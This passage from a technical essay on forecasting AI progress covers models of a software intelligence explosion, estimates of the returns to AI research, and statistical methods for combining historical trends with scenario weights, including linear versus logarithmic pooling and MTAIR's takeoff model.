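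Davidson estimates the speed by adding the growth rates of software quality, computation per dollar and spending on the largest training run. With human investment alone, he gets about 0.7 orders of magnitude a year at first, falling to 0.4 once the largest run can no longer take a growing share of the world's chips. At an average of 0.5, crossing four orders of magnitude takes eight years.

Davidson's full simulation adds more obstacles to human investment, which lengthen the takeoff to 12 years. It also lets AI help with research, which shortens the takeoff to five. Suppose AI takes over half of all research tasks. People can then concentrate on the other half, which doubles output. AI can also do far more work on its own tasks than people did, but the human tasks limit how much this helps. With his best guess for that limit, automating a share *x* of tasks multiplies output by between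 1/(1 − x) and 1/(1 − x)³. This is between 2× and 8× for half the tasks, and between 4× and 64× for three quarters. The extra research raises effective compute, which allows AI to automate more tasks.

Effective compute grows about 2.2× a year over the whole takeoff in the 12-year version and about 6.3× a year in the five-year version. Davidson also ran the simulation many times with different inputs. The takeoff lasted less than 0.8 years in 10% of runs, less than 2.9 years in half, and less than 12.5 years in 90%.

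To turn these durations into rates, a forecaster has to calculate the rate within each run and then collect the results. Dividing the best-guess distance by each duration would be a mistake, because the shortest takeoffs come mostly from runs in which the distance is small. If the distance is one order of magnitude, a takeoff of 0.8 years means about 18× a year, whereas using the best guess of four orders of magnitude would give 100,000× a year.

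Only part of this model comes from past records. Davidson used them to estimate that each doubling of cumulative spending on hardware research produces about five doublings of computation per dollar, and that each doubling for software research produces about 1.25 doublings of software quality. He set the distance, the surge in investment and the strength of the human bottleneck mostly by judgement. He also used judgement in the historical part, assuming that software quality doubles every 2.5 years, or 1.3× a year, although most of the records he consulted showed a doubling every one to two years. He notes that faster software progress would shorten the takeoff.

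### The feedback equation

A smaller model shows when help from AI is enough to keep progress accelerating. It concerns a software intelligence explosion on a fixed stock of chips. Tadepalli starts from a standard equation in the economics of growth:

dA/dt = δ R^λ A^(1−β)

Here *A* is the level of AI software, which for now means its efficiency, and *R* is the amount of research effort. The constant δ sets the units. The exponent λ, which is at most 1, accounts for researchers duplicating one another's work. If λ is 0.5, doubling research effort produces only 1.4 times as much progress. The exponent β is positive and accounts for ideas getting harder to find as software improves.

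Dividing both sides by *A* gives the growth rate of software:

g = δ R^λ A^(−β)

If the number of human researchers never changes, *R* is constant and growth slows down as *A* rises. To keep growth steady, research effort has to increase just fast enough to offset the growing difficulty, which means that λ times the growth rate of *R* must equal β times the growth rate of *A*. Therefore

growth rate of A / growth rate of R = λ/β = r.

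This ratio, *r*, is the returns to research, the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles once. A forecaster can use historical data to estimate *r* for the model by dividing past growth in efficiency by past growth in research effort.

Now suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. If software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so *R* grows in proportion to *A*. Substituting this into the growth rate gives

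g ∝ A^λ × A^(−β) = A^(λ−β).

Growth speeds up as software improves if λ is larger than β, that is, if *r* is above 1. If *r* is below 1, each improvement still helps with the next, but not enough to make up for the increased difficulty.

Each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before. The table shows the months per doubling when λ is 1 and the first doubling takes six months.

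| Doubling | r = 0.7 | r = 1 | r = 1.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Second | 8.1 | 6.0 | 5.1 |
| Third | 10.9 | 6.0 | 4.4 |
| Fourth | 14.6 | 6.0 | 3.7 |
| Fifth | 19.7 | 6.0 | 3.2 |
| Total | 59.3 | 30.0 | 22.4 |

Efficiency grows 4× a year during the first doubling in every column. By the fifth, it grows about 1.5× a year at *r* = 0.7 and 14× a year at *r* = 1.3. Ten doublings, or a gain of about 1,000×, take 27 years at *r* = 0.7 and 2.7 years at *r* = 1.3.

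The value of *r* determines whether growth accelerates, but the pace also depends on λ and on how long the first doubling takes. If λ is 0.5 instead of 1, ten doublings at *r* = 1.3 take 3.6 years. The ratio of λ to β is much easier to estimate from past growth rates than either number alone, so a forecaster usually has to choose λ by judgement.

The form of the equation is also a judgement. At *r* = 1.3 the doublings shorten so quickly that infinitely many of them fit into 41 months, which no real system could achieve. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Forethought, 2026), Toby Ord argues that this kind of growth is harder to reach than such economic models suggest, because it requires the time needed to go once around the feedback loop to approach zero quickly. Ord also describes growth that is faster than exponential but does not become infinite in a finite time.

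Other assumptions can remove the explosion. A post from Princeton's centre for technology policy, CITP, considers a machine whose intelligence grows at a rate proportional to its own logarithm. The machine never stops improving itself, but its intelligence grows barely faster than a straight line. The author finds such diminishing returns plausible because chess programs show them, but nobody knows whether AI design does too.

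Assuming fixed hardware is another simplification. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* adds one loop in which AI designs better chips and another in which AI helps manufacture more of them. These loops are slower than the software loop, but with them progress could accelerate even if the software loop were too weak to cause this alone. Finding that *r* is below 1 therefore rules out only a software intelligence explosion.

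### Estimates of r and the problem of experiments

In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson compared how quickly algorithms had improved in several fields with how quickly research effort had grown, and estimated that *r* is between 1 and 4. This suggests that the loop could sustain itself if AI did all the research.

Tadepalli lists other estimates beside theirs, some below 1 and some above. *Estimating idea production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) gives 0.83 for computer chess, with a range of 0.53 to 1.12. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) gives 1.89 for language models, with a range of 1.07 to 3.21. These figures rest on the assumption that what was true of human researchers will also be true of a much larger population of AI researchers.

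Experiments are the main reason to doubt that assumption, because a fixed stock of chips cannot run more large experiments as the number of researchers grows. Eth and Davidson think that neither this bottleneck nor the months it takes to train a new model from scratch would necessarily stop an explosion, since researchers could run smaller experiments and improve already trained models.

The data do not settle how serious the bottleneck is. Economists measure it with the elasticity of substitution, which describes how easily one input can replace another. Extra researchers can make up for missing computing power if the elasticity is above 1, but not at all if it is 0. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent an intelligence explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimates an elasticity of 2.58 when it counts all the computing power used for research, but about −0.1, effectively 0, when it counts experiments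 at the scale of the largest models. An elasticity of 2.58 hardly restricts a software intelligence explosion, while one near 0 could prevent it even if *r* is well above 1.

### Tadepalli's two conditions

Eth and Davidson start from the point at which AI does all AI research. Tadepalli instead asks what must happen while people still do some of it, and arrives at two conditions. AI must become more efficient at the research tasks it already does, and it must take over the remaining tasks quickly enough. If only efficiency improves, the tasks left to people limit the pace of research, and if AI only takes over more tasks, the same computing power has to be spread across more work.

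The efficiency condition is the familiar one, with *r* measured for the cost of running AI:

efficiency returns = efficiency growth / growth in research effort

Tadepalli's pooled estimate of efficiency growth, described in the previous section, is 0.92 log points a year. He measures research effort by the number of staff at leading AI laboratories, which has grown by 0.86 log points, or about 2.4×, a year. The ratio of efficiency growth to staff growth is 1.07, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 2.52.

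The capability condition depends on how quickly the share of tasks that only people can do is shrinking. Nobody has a full list of AI research tasks, so Tadepalli infers this from METR's time horizon and from how working hours are divided between short and long tasks. By his estimate, each doubling of the time horizon automates about 60% of the remaining human work. The formula is

capability returns = k × s × h / ((1 − σ) × growth in research effort).

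Here *h* is growth in the time horizon (1.93 log points a year), and *s* is the share of that growth that comes from software (0.46). The factor *k* (1.31) converts growth in the time horizon into the rate at which the human share shrinks. The elasticity of substitution between tasks is σ (0.61), and a lower value makes the remaining human tasks a tighter bottleneck. The result is 3.45, with a 95% interval from 0.60 to 8.22.

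Both central estimates are above 1, but Tadepalli's model produces an explosion only if both conditions hold. He drew 200,000 sets of inputs from their ranges, and both conditions held in 49% of the draws. Only the capability condition held in 37%, only the efficiency condition in 7%, and neither in 7%. He does not treat the 49% as a probability, because he chose the ranges to span the published evidence and the data are too noisy to support a precise figure.

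The rate of efficiency growth accounts for 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs. Knowing all the other inputs would remove only 24%, and the remaining 31% comes from combinations of inputs. None of the draws in the slowest fifth for efficiency growth led to an explosion, compared with 85% of those in the fastest fifth.

Small choices about data can move efficiency returns to either side of 1. Dropping the lowest of the four estimates in Tadepalli's pool raises the returns to about 1.26. If research effort includes computing power for experiments as well as staff, it grows by 1.15 log points a year and the returns fall to 0.80. Tadepalli uses the 1.15 figure as the top of his range, but experiments do not otherwise appear in his model. The periods also don't match, since the staff numbers run from late 2022 and the main efficiency estimate covers only April 2024 to November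 2025.

The capability estimate has more room for error, but it also rests on little data. Tadepalli fitted *k* to 15 tasks that took people more than four hours. If he had included all tasks longer than one hour, *k* would have been 0.52 and capability returns would have been about 1.4.

The line between explosion and no explosion matters less than it seems for someone who needs a growth rate. In the simple model from the table, with λ at 1 and a first doubling of six months, ten doublings take 49 months at *r* = 1.07 and 62 months at *r* = 0.99. Tadepalli's definition depends on what eventually happens, so it counts the first case as an explosion and the second as a slowdown, even though the two would be hard to tell apart over a five-year forecast.

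### Why Naam thinks the loop is too weak

In a guest post on the blog Noahpinion in September 2026, Naam argued that the self-improvement loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. He expects AI to improve very quickly and eventually to do research on its own, but doubts this would lead to runaway superintelligence without a major conceptual breakthrough.

Much of Naam's evidence comes from OpenAI's records of its own research. On tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes, OpenAI's models succeeded without human help 86% of the time. Over the first seven months of 2026, they could do tasks of about 15 minutes with 80% success, and July was similar to the average. Naam estimates from benchmark scores that a recent OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, should be able to do METR coding tasks of about four hours, which is 16 times as long.

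That gap is good evidence that benchmarks exaggerate how much research AI can do today. It matters less for Tadepalli's capability condition, which depends on how fast the time horizon grows, not its level. If real research tasks are always 16 times harder, AI needs four more doublings of its time horizon to do them. At METR's recent pace of one doubling every 131 days, this delays automation by about 17 months but doesn't change the returns.

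The lack of change over seven months would matter more if it continued. With Tadepalli's other inputs, the time horizon must double at least once every 15 months to meet the capability condition. At that pace, July's figure would be only about 15% above the mid-period level, a rise that would be hard to notice in such data. At METR's pace, it would be about 60% above that level. OpenAI's records are therefore hard to reconcile with METR's trend on research tasks, but they do not show that growth is below the threshold.

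Naam also argues from diminishing returns. According to Noah Smith's summary of the debate, *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?* (2026), Naam's reasons are that successive improvements in AI speed up research by less and less, that further progress needs exponentially more computing power and money, and that progress had not yet accelerated. METR has since reported an acceleration at Anthropic and attributed most of it to AI. Smith also cites the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, who conclude that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. The feedback equation already includes this effect, because β is positive. This rules out an explosion only if ideas become harder to find faster than additional AI researchers can compensate.

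Partial automation could explain much of the difference between Naam and Tadepalli. Suppose that 1% better AI increases research output by φ%, where φ is 1 if AI does all the research and close to 0 if it does almost none. Growth then accelerates only if *r* × φ is above 1. With Tadepalli's *r* of 1.07, a loop that is 5 to 10 times too weak implies a φ of about 0.1 to 0.2. Both could then be right about AI in 2026, and the loop would strengthen as AI took over more of the work.

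They disagree more deeply if Naam's figure also applies after full automation. φ would then be 1, so *r* itself would have to be between 0.1 and 0.2, while the central estimates Tadepalli lists are between 0.8 and 4. Only the lowest efficiency estimate in his pool, 9% growth a year, would give an *r* of about 0.1. Even an *r* of 0.2 would mean that staff growth of 2.4× a year had improved efficiency by only about 20% a year, far less than most direct measurements show. Naam's case is therefore stronger as an account of how little research AI does unaided now than as an estimate of what would happen once AI did all of it.

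## How the two are combined into one distribution

How a forecaster should combine a growth rate from past records with a range of rates for each scenario depends on how the estimates are related. If one describes a class of similar cases and the other describes the case in hand, the forecaster moves the estimate for the case towards the estimate for the class. If they describe mutually exclusive scenarios, the forecaster averages them, weighted by probability. If they are rival estimates of the same quantity, the forecaster pools them, and the two usual ways of pooling can give very different answers.

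### Adjusting from the class average

Kahneman and Tversky (1977), in *Intuitive Prediction*, a report for the US defence research agency, proposed a five-step procedure for correcting an expert's guess. The expert chooses a reference class, estimates the average and spread of outcomes in it, makes an intuitive estimate for the case in hand, and judges how well such estimates usually predict outcomes. In the last step, the expert moves the estimate towards the class average:

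corrected estimate = class average + ρ × (intuitive estimate − class average)

Here ρ is the correlation between predictions and outcomes. It is 0 if the expert's impressions are worthless and 1 if they are perfect.

In their example, an expert expects a book to sell 12,000 copies, when similar books average 4,000. If there is no record of past predictions, the expert can estimate ρ by asking how often they would correctly pick the better seller of two manuscripts. Doubling that share and subtracting 1 gives a rough value. An expert who would be right 80% of the time has a ρ of 0.6, so the corrected forecast is 4,000 + 0.6 × 8,000 = 8,800 copies.

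The correction is needed because people tend to match their predictions to their impressions. An editor who ranks a manuscript in the top 5% predicts sales in the top 5%, although sales also depend on things the editor cannot see. Predictions made this way are as spread out as the outcomes, so linear regression multiplies their distance from the average by ρ.

The formula assumes that the expert hasn't already allowed for uncertainty. If the expert had privately lowered the estimate from 12,000 to 8,800, applying the formula again would give 6,880, which is too low. Kahneman and Tversky suggest asking the expert what share of manuscripts would be more impressive than this one, and what share of books sell more than the prediction. If the two shares are about equal, the estimate still needs correcting.

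The formula also assumes that past guesses were right on average. *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (2013) applies it to a railway that planners expect to cost $4 billion, when similar railways averaged $7 billion. With a ρ of 0.6, the corrected estimate is $5.2 billion. But if the planners of those earlier railways also guessed about $4 billion, the new guess is typical and the best forecast is $7 billion. Shrinking corrects guesses that are too extreme, but a forecaster has to remove any shared optimism separately.

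The same correlation gives the width of the forecast. If the class has an interval of width *c*, the interval for the individual case is

c × √(1 − ρ²).

With a ρ of 0.4, the combined interval is still 92% as wide as the class interval, so moderately good knowledge of a case removes little uncertainty. Kahneman and Tversky preferred this calculation to asking experts for a range. In the studies they reviewed, the truth typically fell outside people's 98% intervals more than 25% of the time. Weather forecasters did much better, which Kahneman and Tversky attributed to repetition and quick feedback. People who forecast AI growth over five or ten years get little of either.

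For AI, the calculation works best in orders of magnitude. Suppose that efficiency in a class of comparable technologies grows 3× a year, and that a forecaster who has studied current AI research estimates 10×. If the forecaster could correctly pick the faster-improving of two technologies 70% of the time, ρ is about 0.4. The corrected rate is 0.48 + 0.4 × (1 − 0.48) = 0.69 orders of magnitude a year, or about 4.9×.

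The 70% is the weak point because hardly anyone has a record of such predictions. Kahneman and Tversky warn that hindsight makes outcomes seem more predictable than they were. They also had not tested the procedure systematically. *Distributional Reference Class Forecasting of Corporate Sales Growth With Multiple Reference Variables* (2024), a paper on forecasting company sales, points out that Kahneman and Tversky gave no general rule for building the reference class beyond using similar cases.

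They also accepted that some problems, such as predicting the date of a cure for leukaemia, have almost no relevant class. Changing the units sometimes helps. The costs of development projects in different technologies are hard to compare, but their percentage overruns may be comparable. An AI forecaster can similarly predict the pace of progress as a multiple of its previous rate, as in the earlier comparison with DNA sequencing.

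They discuss an objection that matters a good deal for AI, which is that corrected forecasts stay close to the class average and so almost never predict an exceptional outcome. Their answer is that a fallible forecaster can catch the few exceptional cases only by wrongly expecting many others. This is a good reason to shrink a single best guess toward the average, but it doesn't help someone who needs the probability of an exceptional outcome, which a bell curve around the corrected estimate may badly understate. Experts also tend to assume normal conditions, and often say that "all bets are off" if those change. Scenarios can bring the abnormal conditions back into the forecast.

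### Averaging over exclusive scenarios

If exactly one of several scenarios will happen, the probability of any progress rate *g* is

p(g) = Σ w_s × p(g | s),

where *w_s* is the weight of scenario *s* and p(g | s) is the distribution of rates if that scenario happens. This is the law of total probability. *Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026) uses the same law to combine forecasts from several statistical models, weighting each model by its probability of being correct given the data.

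The scenarios must not overlap. "AI automates research" and "chip supply stalls" could both come true, so a forecaster has to split them into four combinations. The scenarios must also cover everything that could happen, which in practice means keeping some probability for whatever the forecaster has missed. *My AI Opinions*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, does this informally for the arrival of advanced AI. It leaves room for dates after 2045, partly because its author might be "fundamentally wrong about everything" and partly to make space for the outside view.

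The variance of the mixture has two parts. If scenario *s* has mean μ_s and standard deviation σ_s, and μ is the weighted average of the means, then

total variance = Σ w_s σ_s² + Σ w_s (μ_s − μ)².

The first sum is the uncertainty within each scenario, and the second is the uncertainty about which scenario will happen. Tadepalli averaged the standard deviations, as described earlier, which left out the second kind of uncertainty.

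An invented example shows how the formula works. Let *M* be the future rate of progress divided by the past rate, with both measured in orders of magnitude per year. If algorithmic efficiency has been growing 3× a year, *M* = 2 means it will grow 3², or 9×, a year. A forecaster considers three scenarios and gives log₁₀ *M* a bell curve in each.

| Scenario | Weight | Median *M* | Standard deviation of log₁₀ *M* | 90% range of *M* | Chance that *M* exceeds 2 |
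|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stall | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.15 | 0.17 to 0.53 | almost 0 |
| Trend | 0.55 | 1 | 0.15 | 0.57 to 1.8 | 0.022 |
| Fast | 0.30 | 3 | 0.30 | 0.96 to 9.4 | 0.72 |

The chance that progress more than doubles its pace is

0.15 × 0 + 0.55 × 0.022 + 0.30 × 0.72 ≈ 0.23.

Nearly all of this comes from the fast scenario. The mixture has a median of 1.09, close to the old pace, and a 90% range of 0.26 to 5.9. For efficiency that had been growing 3× a year, that range corresponds to growth of 1.3× to about 600× a year.

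The means of log₁₀ *M* are −0.52, 0 and 0.48, and their weighted average is 0.065. The variance within scenarios is

0.15 × 0.15² + 0.55 × 0.15² + 0.30 × 0.30² ≈ 0.043,

and the variance between them is about 0.105. The total is 0.148, of which 71% lies between scenarios. This tells the forecaster where more research would help. Learning the exact pace within every scenario would reduce the standard deviation of log₁₀ *M* only from 0.38 to 0.32. Learning which scenario will happen would reduce it to about 0.21 on average.

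The combined distribution depends heavily on the scenario weights, which come from surveys, markets, models or judgement. Moving 0.10 of weight from the trend scenario to the fast one raises the chance that *M* exceeds 2 from 0.23 to 0.30.

### Pooling rival estimates of one quantity

Forecasters often have several estimates of the same quantity rather than one estimate for each scenario. Epoch AI reviewed older forecasts of when transformative AI would arrive and found that a leading inside-view model had a median of 2052, while a leading outside-view model had a median after 2100. The two models estimate the same date by different methods, and both could be partly right. They aren't separate scenarios, because neither describes a course of events that excludes the other.

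The simplest way to combine such estimates is linear pooling, a weighted average of the probabilities. The formula is the same as for scenarios, but the weights now express how much the forecaster trusts each source. *Aggregating Learned Probabilistic Beliefs* (2013) traces the method to a 1961 proposal by Stone, though people usually credit Laplace. Critics have often called the usual ways of choosing the weights ad hoc.

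Logarithmic pooling multiplies the distributions instead:

p(g) ∝ p₁(g)^w₁ × p₂(g)^w₂ × … × pₙ(g)^wₙ

In a logarithmic pool, the weights add up to 1, and the forecaster rescales the result so that the probabilities do too. For a question with two possible answers, this is the same as averaging the log odds. *No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses* (2022) gives the example of two sources that assign an event probabilities of 0.001 and 0.5. The logarithmic pool is about 0.03, while the linear pool is 0.25.

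Logarithmic pooling multiplies the sources' probabilities, so a source that gives an outcome almost no probability sharply lowers the pooled probability, even if the others give it a high probability. This makes the method unsuitable for mutually exclusive scenarios. In the example above, it gives a chance of about 0.018 that *M* exceeds 2, compared with 0.23 for the mixture. The stall and trend scenarios rightly give almost no probability to *M* = 3, since they describe worlds in which progress does not speed up, but multiplication treats this as evidence against a speed-up. The pooled distribution has a median of 0.88 and a 90% range from 0.46 to 1.7, which excludes the centre of a scenario to which the forecaster gave a 30% chance.

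*LLM-Prior* (2025) states that logarithmic pooling is the only method that always turns log-concave inputs, a family of single-peaked distributions that includes bell curves, into a log-concave result. It therefore merges the inputs' separate peaks into one. This is useful when the peaks differ only because of noise in the sources, but when they represent different scenarios, it loses the information that distinguishes them.

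The main theoretical argument for logarithmic pooling is that forecasters get the same result whether they update on new data before or after pooling their distributions, provided they agree on how strongly the data support each possible rate. Statisticians call this property external Bayesianity, and *Composite Bayesian inference* (2015) explains that it requires the weights to add up to 1.

Linear pooling fails this test if the weights stay fixed. In a mixture of scenarios, the weights should change as evidence changes the probability of each scenario. If the forecaster in the example learned that *M* was exactly 2, the weight of the fast scenario would rise from 0.30 to 0.63. A mixture whose weights update this way is fully consistent.

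Linear pooling has the advantage that the chance of "a stall or a slowdown" is the same whether the forecaster pools the two chances separately and then adds them, or adds them within each source and then pools the sums. With logarithmic pooling, the two methods can give different answers. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) notes that no formula has both this property and external Bayesianity. Some statisticians reply that lacking either property doesn't matter much, since a pooled distribution isn't any one person's belief and needn't behave like one.

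The choice then depends on what information the sources draw on. *Quantitative Methods in Finance* favours the logarithmic pool when whoever combines the forecasts can be sure that some experts used distinct data. In *Combining Multiple Probability Predictions Using a Simple Logit Model* (2014), Satopää and colleagues compared several methods using about 1,300 people's forecasts on 69 geopolitical questions, and averaging log odds beat averaging probabilities. Each forecaster gave an overall judgement, presumably after considering more than one way events could go.

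The case is different when someone has two experts and no idea which to believe. *Average probabilities, not log odds* discusses one expert who puts an event at 10% and another who puts it at 1%. Averaging the probabilities gives 5.5%, while averaging the log odds gives 3.2%. If the real uncertainty is about which expert is right, then only one of them can be right, and the law of total probability gives 5.5%.

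For AI progress rates, the pooling method matters little when the sources agree. Tadepalli's figures for *The Price of Progress* and for the 2024 estimate by Ho and colleagues are 1.17 and 0.99 log points a year. With equal weights, linear pooling gives a mean of 1.08 log points, equivalent to 2.9× a year, and logarithmic pooling gives 1.04, or 2.8×. Adding the Gundlach estimate of 0.09 log points, again with equal weights, moves the centre of the logarithmic pool to 1.9× a year. That rate has some probability under all three sources but is not the most likely rate under any of them. A linear pool would instead have separate peaks near 1.1× and 3×.

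### Reference classes that differ by orders of magnitude

Arithmetic and geometric averages differ most when some estimates are close to zero. Freitas-Groff (2023), in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, collected reference classes for the chance that superhuman AI causes human extinction. This is a risk rather than a growth rate, but the math for combining classes is the same. He averaged the estimates within each class and then averaged across classes, using both arithmetic and geometric means. He took the geometric means of odds, which is equivalent to averaging log odds.

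| Reference class, 50-year chance | Arithmetic average | Geometric average |
|---|---|---|
| Species lost after a more capable species appears | 6.69% | 0.524% |
| Other alleged threats of human extinction | 0.0054% | 0.00037% |
| Serious defects in products | 2.29% | 0.065% |
| Extinction from earlier threatening inventions | 3.94% | 2.78% |
| All classes combined | 3.75% | 0.032% |

The combined figures come from the same data but differ by a factor of more than 100. Within the first three classes, the factor is between 13 and 36. The class of earlier inventions shows little difference because its estimates are fairly close together, between 0.6% and 6.3%.

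Geometric averages also need special treatment for zeros, since a single zero makes the whole average zero. Freitas-Groff replaced each zero with the next-lowest value in its class, so that value strongly affects the result. At least one of his figures needs checking, because he reports a geometric average of 0.139% for current AI systems, and an average can't exceed the largest estimate in the class, which is 0.104%.

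He doesn't choose between the arithmetic and geometric averages, and his summary gives a range from about 0.03% to 4%. The arithmetic average is better if the forecaster thinks one of these classes is the right guide but doesn't know which. Someone who expects AI to resemble new species has no reason to reduce their risk estimate a hundredfold because asteroids rarely hit the Earth. The geometric average makes more sense if each class provides independent evidence about the same risk, but megafauna extinctions, car recalls and asteroid strikes hardly do that.

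### The Modeling Transformative AI Risks project

The Modeling Transformative AI Risks project (MTAIR) of 2021–22 was the fullest early attempt to combine historical rates and scenarios in one model. Its summary report, *Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* (2022), maps the main disagreements about advanced AI and how they depend on each other. *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities* describes the part of the model that covers economic growth after the arrival of high-level machine intelligence, which the project defines as machines that can do, or quickly learn to do, almost all economically relevant information-processing tasks that people do.

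The model first asks whether there will be an intelligence explosion. On the software path, three conditions have to hold:

- further gains in intelligence do not become steeply harder;
- there is no ceiling just above human level;
- progress depends mainly on the intelligence already achieved, and not on physical processes that nobody can speed up.

A second path is hardware research by AI. Under the model's assumptions, if either path leads to an explosion, economic growth becomes roughly hyperbolic, with each doubling taking less time than the one before.

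If there is no explosion, the economy moves to a new, faster exponential rate. The project first estimates the size of this speed-up from the agricultural and industrial revolutions, which on their own would suggest that the economy might next double every few days or weeks. It then adjusts the estimate by judgement, raising it if gains in intelligence are easy around human level, do not become steeply harder and have no nearby limit, and lowering it if these conditions fail. The result would be a log-normal distribution, because the uncertainty covers several orders of magnitude.

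The project used the model's outputs to summarise four views. The economist Robin Hanson, who appears beside Yudkowsky and Christiano, has long argued with Yudkowsky about AI takeoff.

| Question | Yudkowsky | Christiano | Hanson | Sceptic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is there an intelligence explosion? | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Is there a sudden jump even without self-improvement? | Yes | No | No | No |
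| How fast does the economy grow? | Roughly hyperbolic, with no significant doublings on the way | Roughly hyperbolic, with complete doublings of about a year on the way | Doubles in weeks to months | Doubles in years or longer |
| Do many systems have comparable capabilities? | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The third row shows how much uncertainty can remain within a single scenario. Hanson and the sceptic both reject an explosion, but an economy that doubles every month grows by a factor of about 4,000 a year, while one that doubles every two years grows by a factor of 1.4. In this model, unlike the invented example, the no-explosion scenario needs a very wide spread of its own.

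The structure is hard to turn into a single distribution of rates for two reasons. First, hyperbolic growth has no constant rate, so the explosion branch has no p(g) unless the forecaster picks a date or a level of output at which to measure growth. Second, the branches share inputs. An explosion has three conditions, and the full upward adjustment requires two of them. Without an explosion, the full adjustment is therefore possible only if the third condition failed, meaning that software progress depended on slow physical processes. When adjusting the speed-up in the no-explosion branch, the forecaster has to use the probability that gains are easy given no explosion, because the overall probability would make that branch too fast.

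Much of the model in *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities* was still a plan. The project still intended to produce the log-normal estimate, and to get probabilities from experts in a later phase. The paper has no settled definition of a "fundamental breakthrough" and gives only provisional bands for how many might remain, such as up to nine in the "few" case and 10 to 100 in the "intermediate" case. The model leaves out explosions that need hardware and software to improve together, and the paper notes that slow politics and regulation could lengthen the doubling times.

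A later MTAIR model, on existential risk from AI, does combine numbers, but more simply. *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* lets the user weight a step-by-step inside-view argument against outside-view considerations. The outside view has a fixed weight of 1, so giving the inside view a weight of 3 counts it three times as heavily. The article says that merging the two kinds of argument in any deep way seems close to impossible. A weighted average avoids the need to merge them, but the user must decide how far to trust each side, and the average does not account for whether they rest on the same evidence.

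### Counting the same history twice

The inside and outside views often share evidence because the people who create the scenarios know the history. This overlap can enter through the trend, the scenario weights or the definition of a scenario.

The spread of the trend scenario should include only the variation expected if the trend continues. A forecaster who estimates it from a long record that includes past slumps and surges, then adds separate scenarios for a stall and a fast period, counts those slumps and surges twice. In the invented example, if this mistake doubles the trend scenario's standard deviation from 0.15 to 0.30, the chance that *M* exceeds 2 rises from 0.23 to 0.30 without any new evidence.

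A recent acceleration can have the same effect. AI capabilities have improved faster since the first reasoning models appeared. A forecaster might respond by raising the median of the trend scenario to 1.3, which gives a 0.27 chance that *M* exceeds 2, or by leaving the trend scenario unchanged and raising the weight of the fast scenario to 0.40, which gives 0.30. Doing both gives 0.34. Making both changes can be justified if the acceleration makes further acceleration more likely, but the forecaster has to argue for that separately. The forecaster also has to define the old rate carefully, because if it already includes the faster years, a fast scenario at three times that rate counts the acceleration again.

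Judgements that draw on several analogies have a similar problem, because the analogies may overlap. MTAIR planned to use human evolution, cultural history, the human brain and the record of AI itself to estimate how hard further gains in intelligence would be, with a method that treats each piece of evidence as independent. Suppose two analogies each favour easy gains by three to one. If they are independent, together they raise a 50% probability to 90%, but if the second restates the first, the probability should rise only to 75%. *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* makes the same point about arguments, whose assumptions overlap too much for a simple tally.

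Freitas-Groff dealt with overlap by giving less weight to reference classes that were two approaches to the same estimate. This is rough, but it stops a forecaster from gaining confidence by describing one record in several ways. A more thorough remedy is to write down which data each number is based on and, where possible, use different data for the trend and the scenarios. For example, the trend could be based on past training compute, and the scenarios on estimates of chip supply and research automation.

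### Averaging rates and averaging dates

Many people want a progress rate so they can estimate a date, but the average rate does not give the average date. Suppose some level of algorithmic efficiency is ten years away at the old pace. At a constant multiple *M*, it takes 10/*M* years. In the invented example, using the mean *M* of 1.77 gives 5.6 years, but averaging the times across all possible values of *M* gives 12.4 years.

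The gap arises because slow progress adds more years than fast progress saves. At the stall scenario's median pace, the goal takes 33 years, 23 more than at the old pace. The fast scenario's median pace saves fewer than seven years. If the stall scenario included any chance that progress stops permanently, the average time would be infinite.

The median does not have this problem. A faster pace always means an earlier date, so the median *M* of 1.09 corresponds exactly to the median time of 9.2 years. Probabilities carry over in the same way. Reaching the goal within five years requires *M* to exceed 2, which has a probability of 0.23. Pooling the scenarios logarithmically would give only 0.018.

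In more complex models, forecasters usually get such figures by simulation. They draw a scenario according to its weight, draw a pace from that scenario, calculate the date, and repeat thousands of times. Each run should keep its scenario for as long as the scenario is meant to last. If the program drew a new one every year, fast and slow years would largely cancel out, and the mixture's 15% or so chance that progress runs at less than half its old pace for a decade would almost disappear.

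## How probable each scenario is taken to be

A simulation of this kind needs a weight for every scenario. A forecaster can estimate the weights from how often comparable events have happened, ask experts for them, or count how many runs of a model end in each scenario. The resulting probabilities are hard to compare because they usually concern different events. The sources below give 8% for artificial general intelligence by 2036, 14% for "rapid" AI progress by 2030 and 49% for a software intelligence explosion. None of these is automatically the right weight for a "fast" scenario in another model.

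### A prior from reference classes

Some scenarios begin with an event that has never happened, so there is no past frequency to use. Davidson's *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (2021), an earlier report for Open Philanthropy, is about one such event, the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI). He defines AGI as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. He asked what probability of AGI would be reasonable for someone who knew how much effort had gone into AI research since 1956, and that it had not yet produced AGI, but knew nothing about what AI systems could do.

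The textbook tool for this is Laplace's rule of succession. After *n* failures and no successes, the rule gives the next attempt a 1/(n + 2) chance of success, as if the forecaster had seen one success and one failure before the real attempts began. AI became a research field at a conference at Dartmouth College in 1956. If each year since then counts as an attempt, there had been 64 failures by 2020, and the rule gives a 1/66 chance of AGI in the next year and about a 20% chance by 2036.

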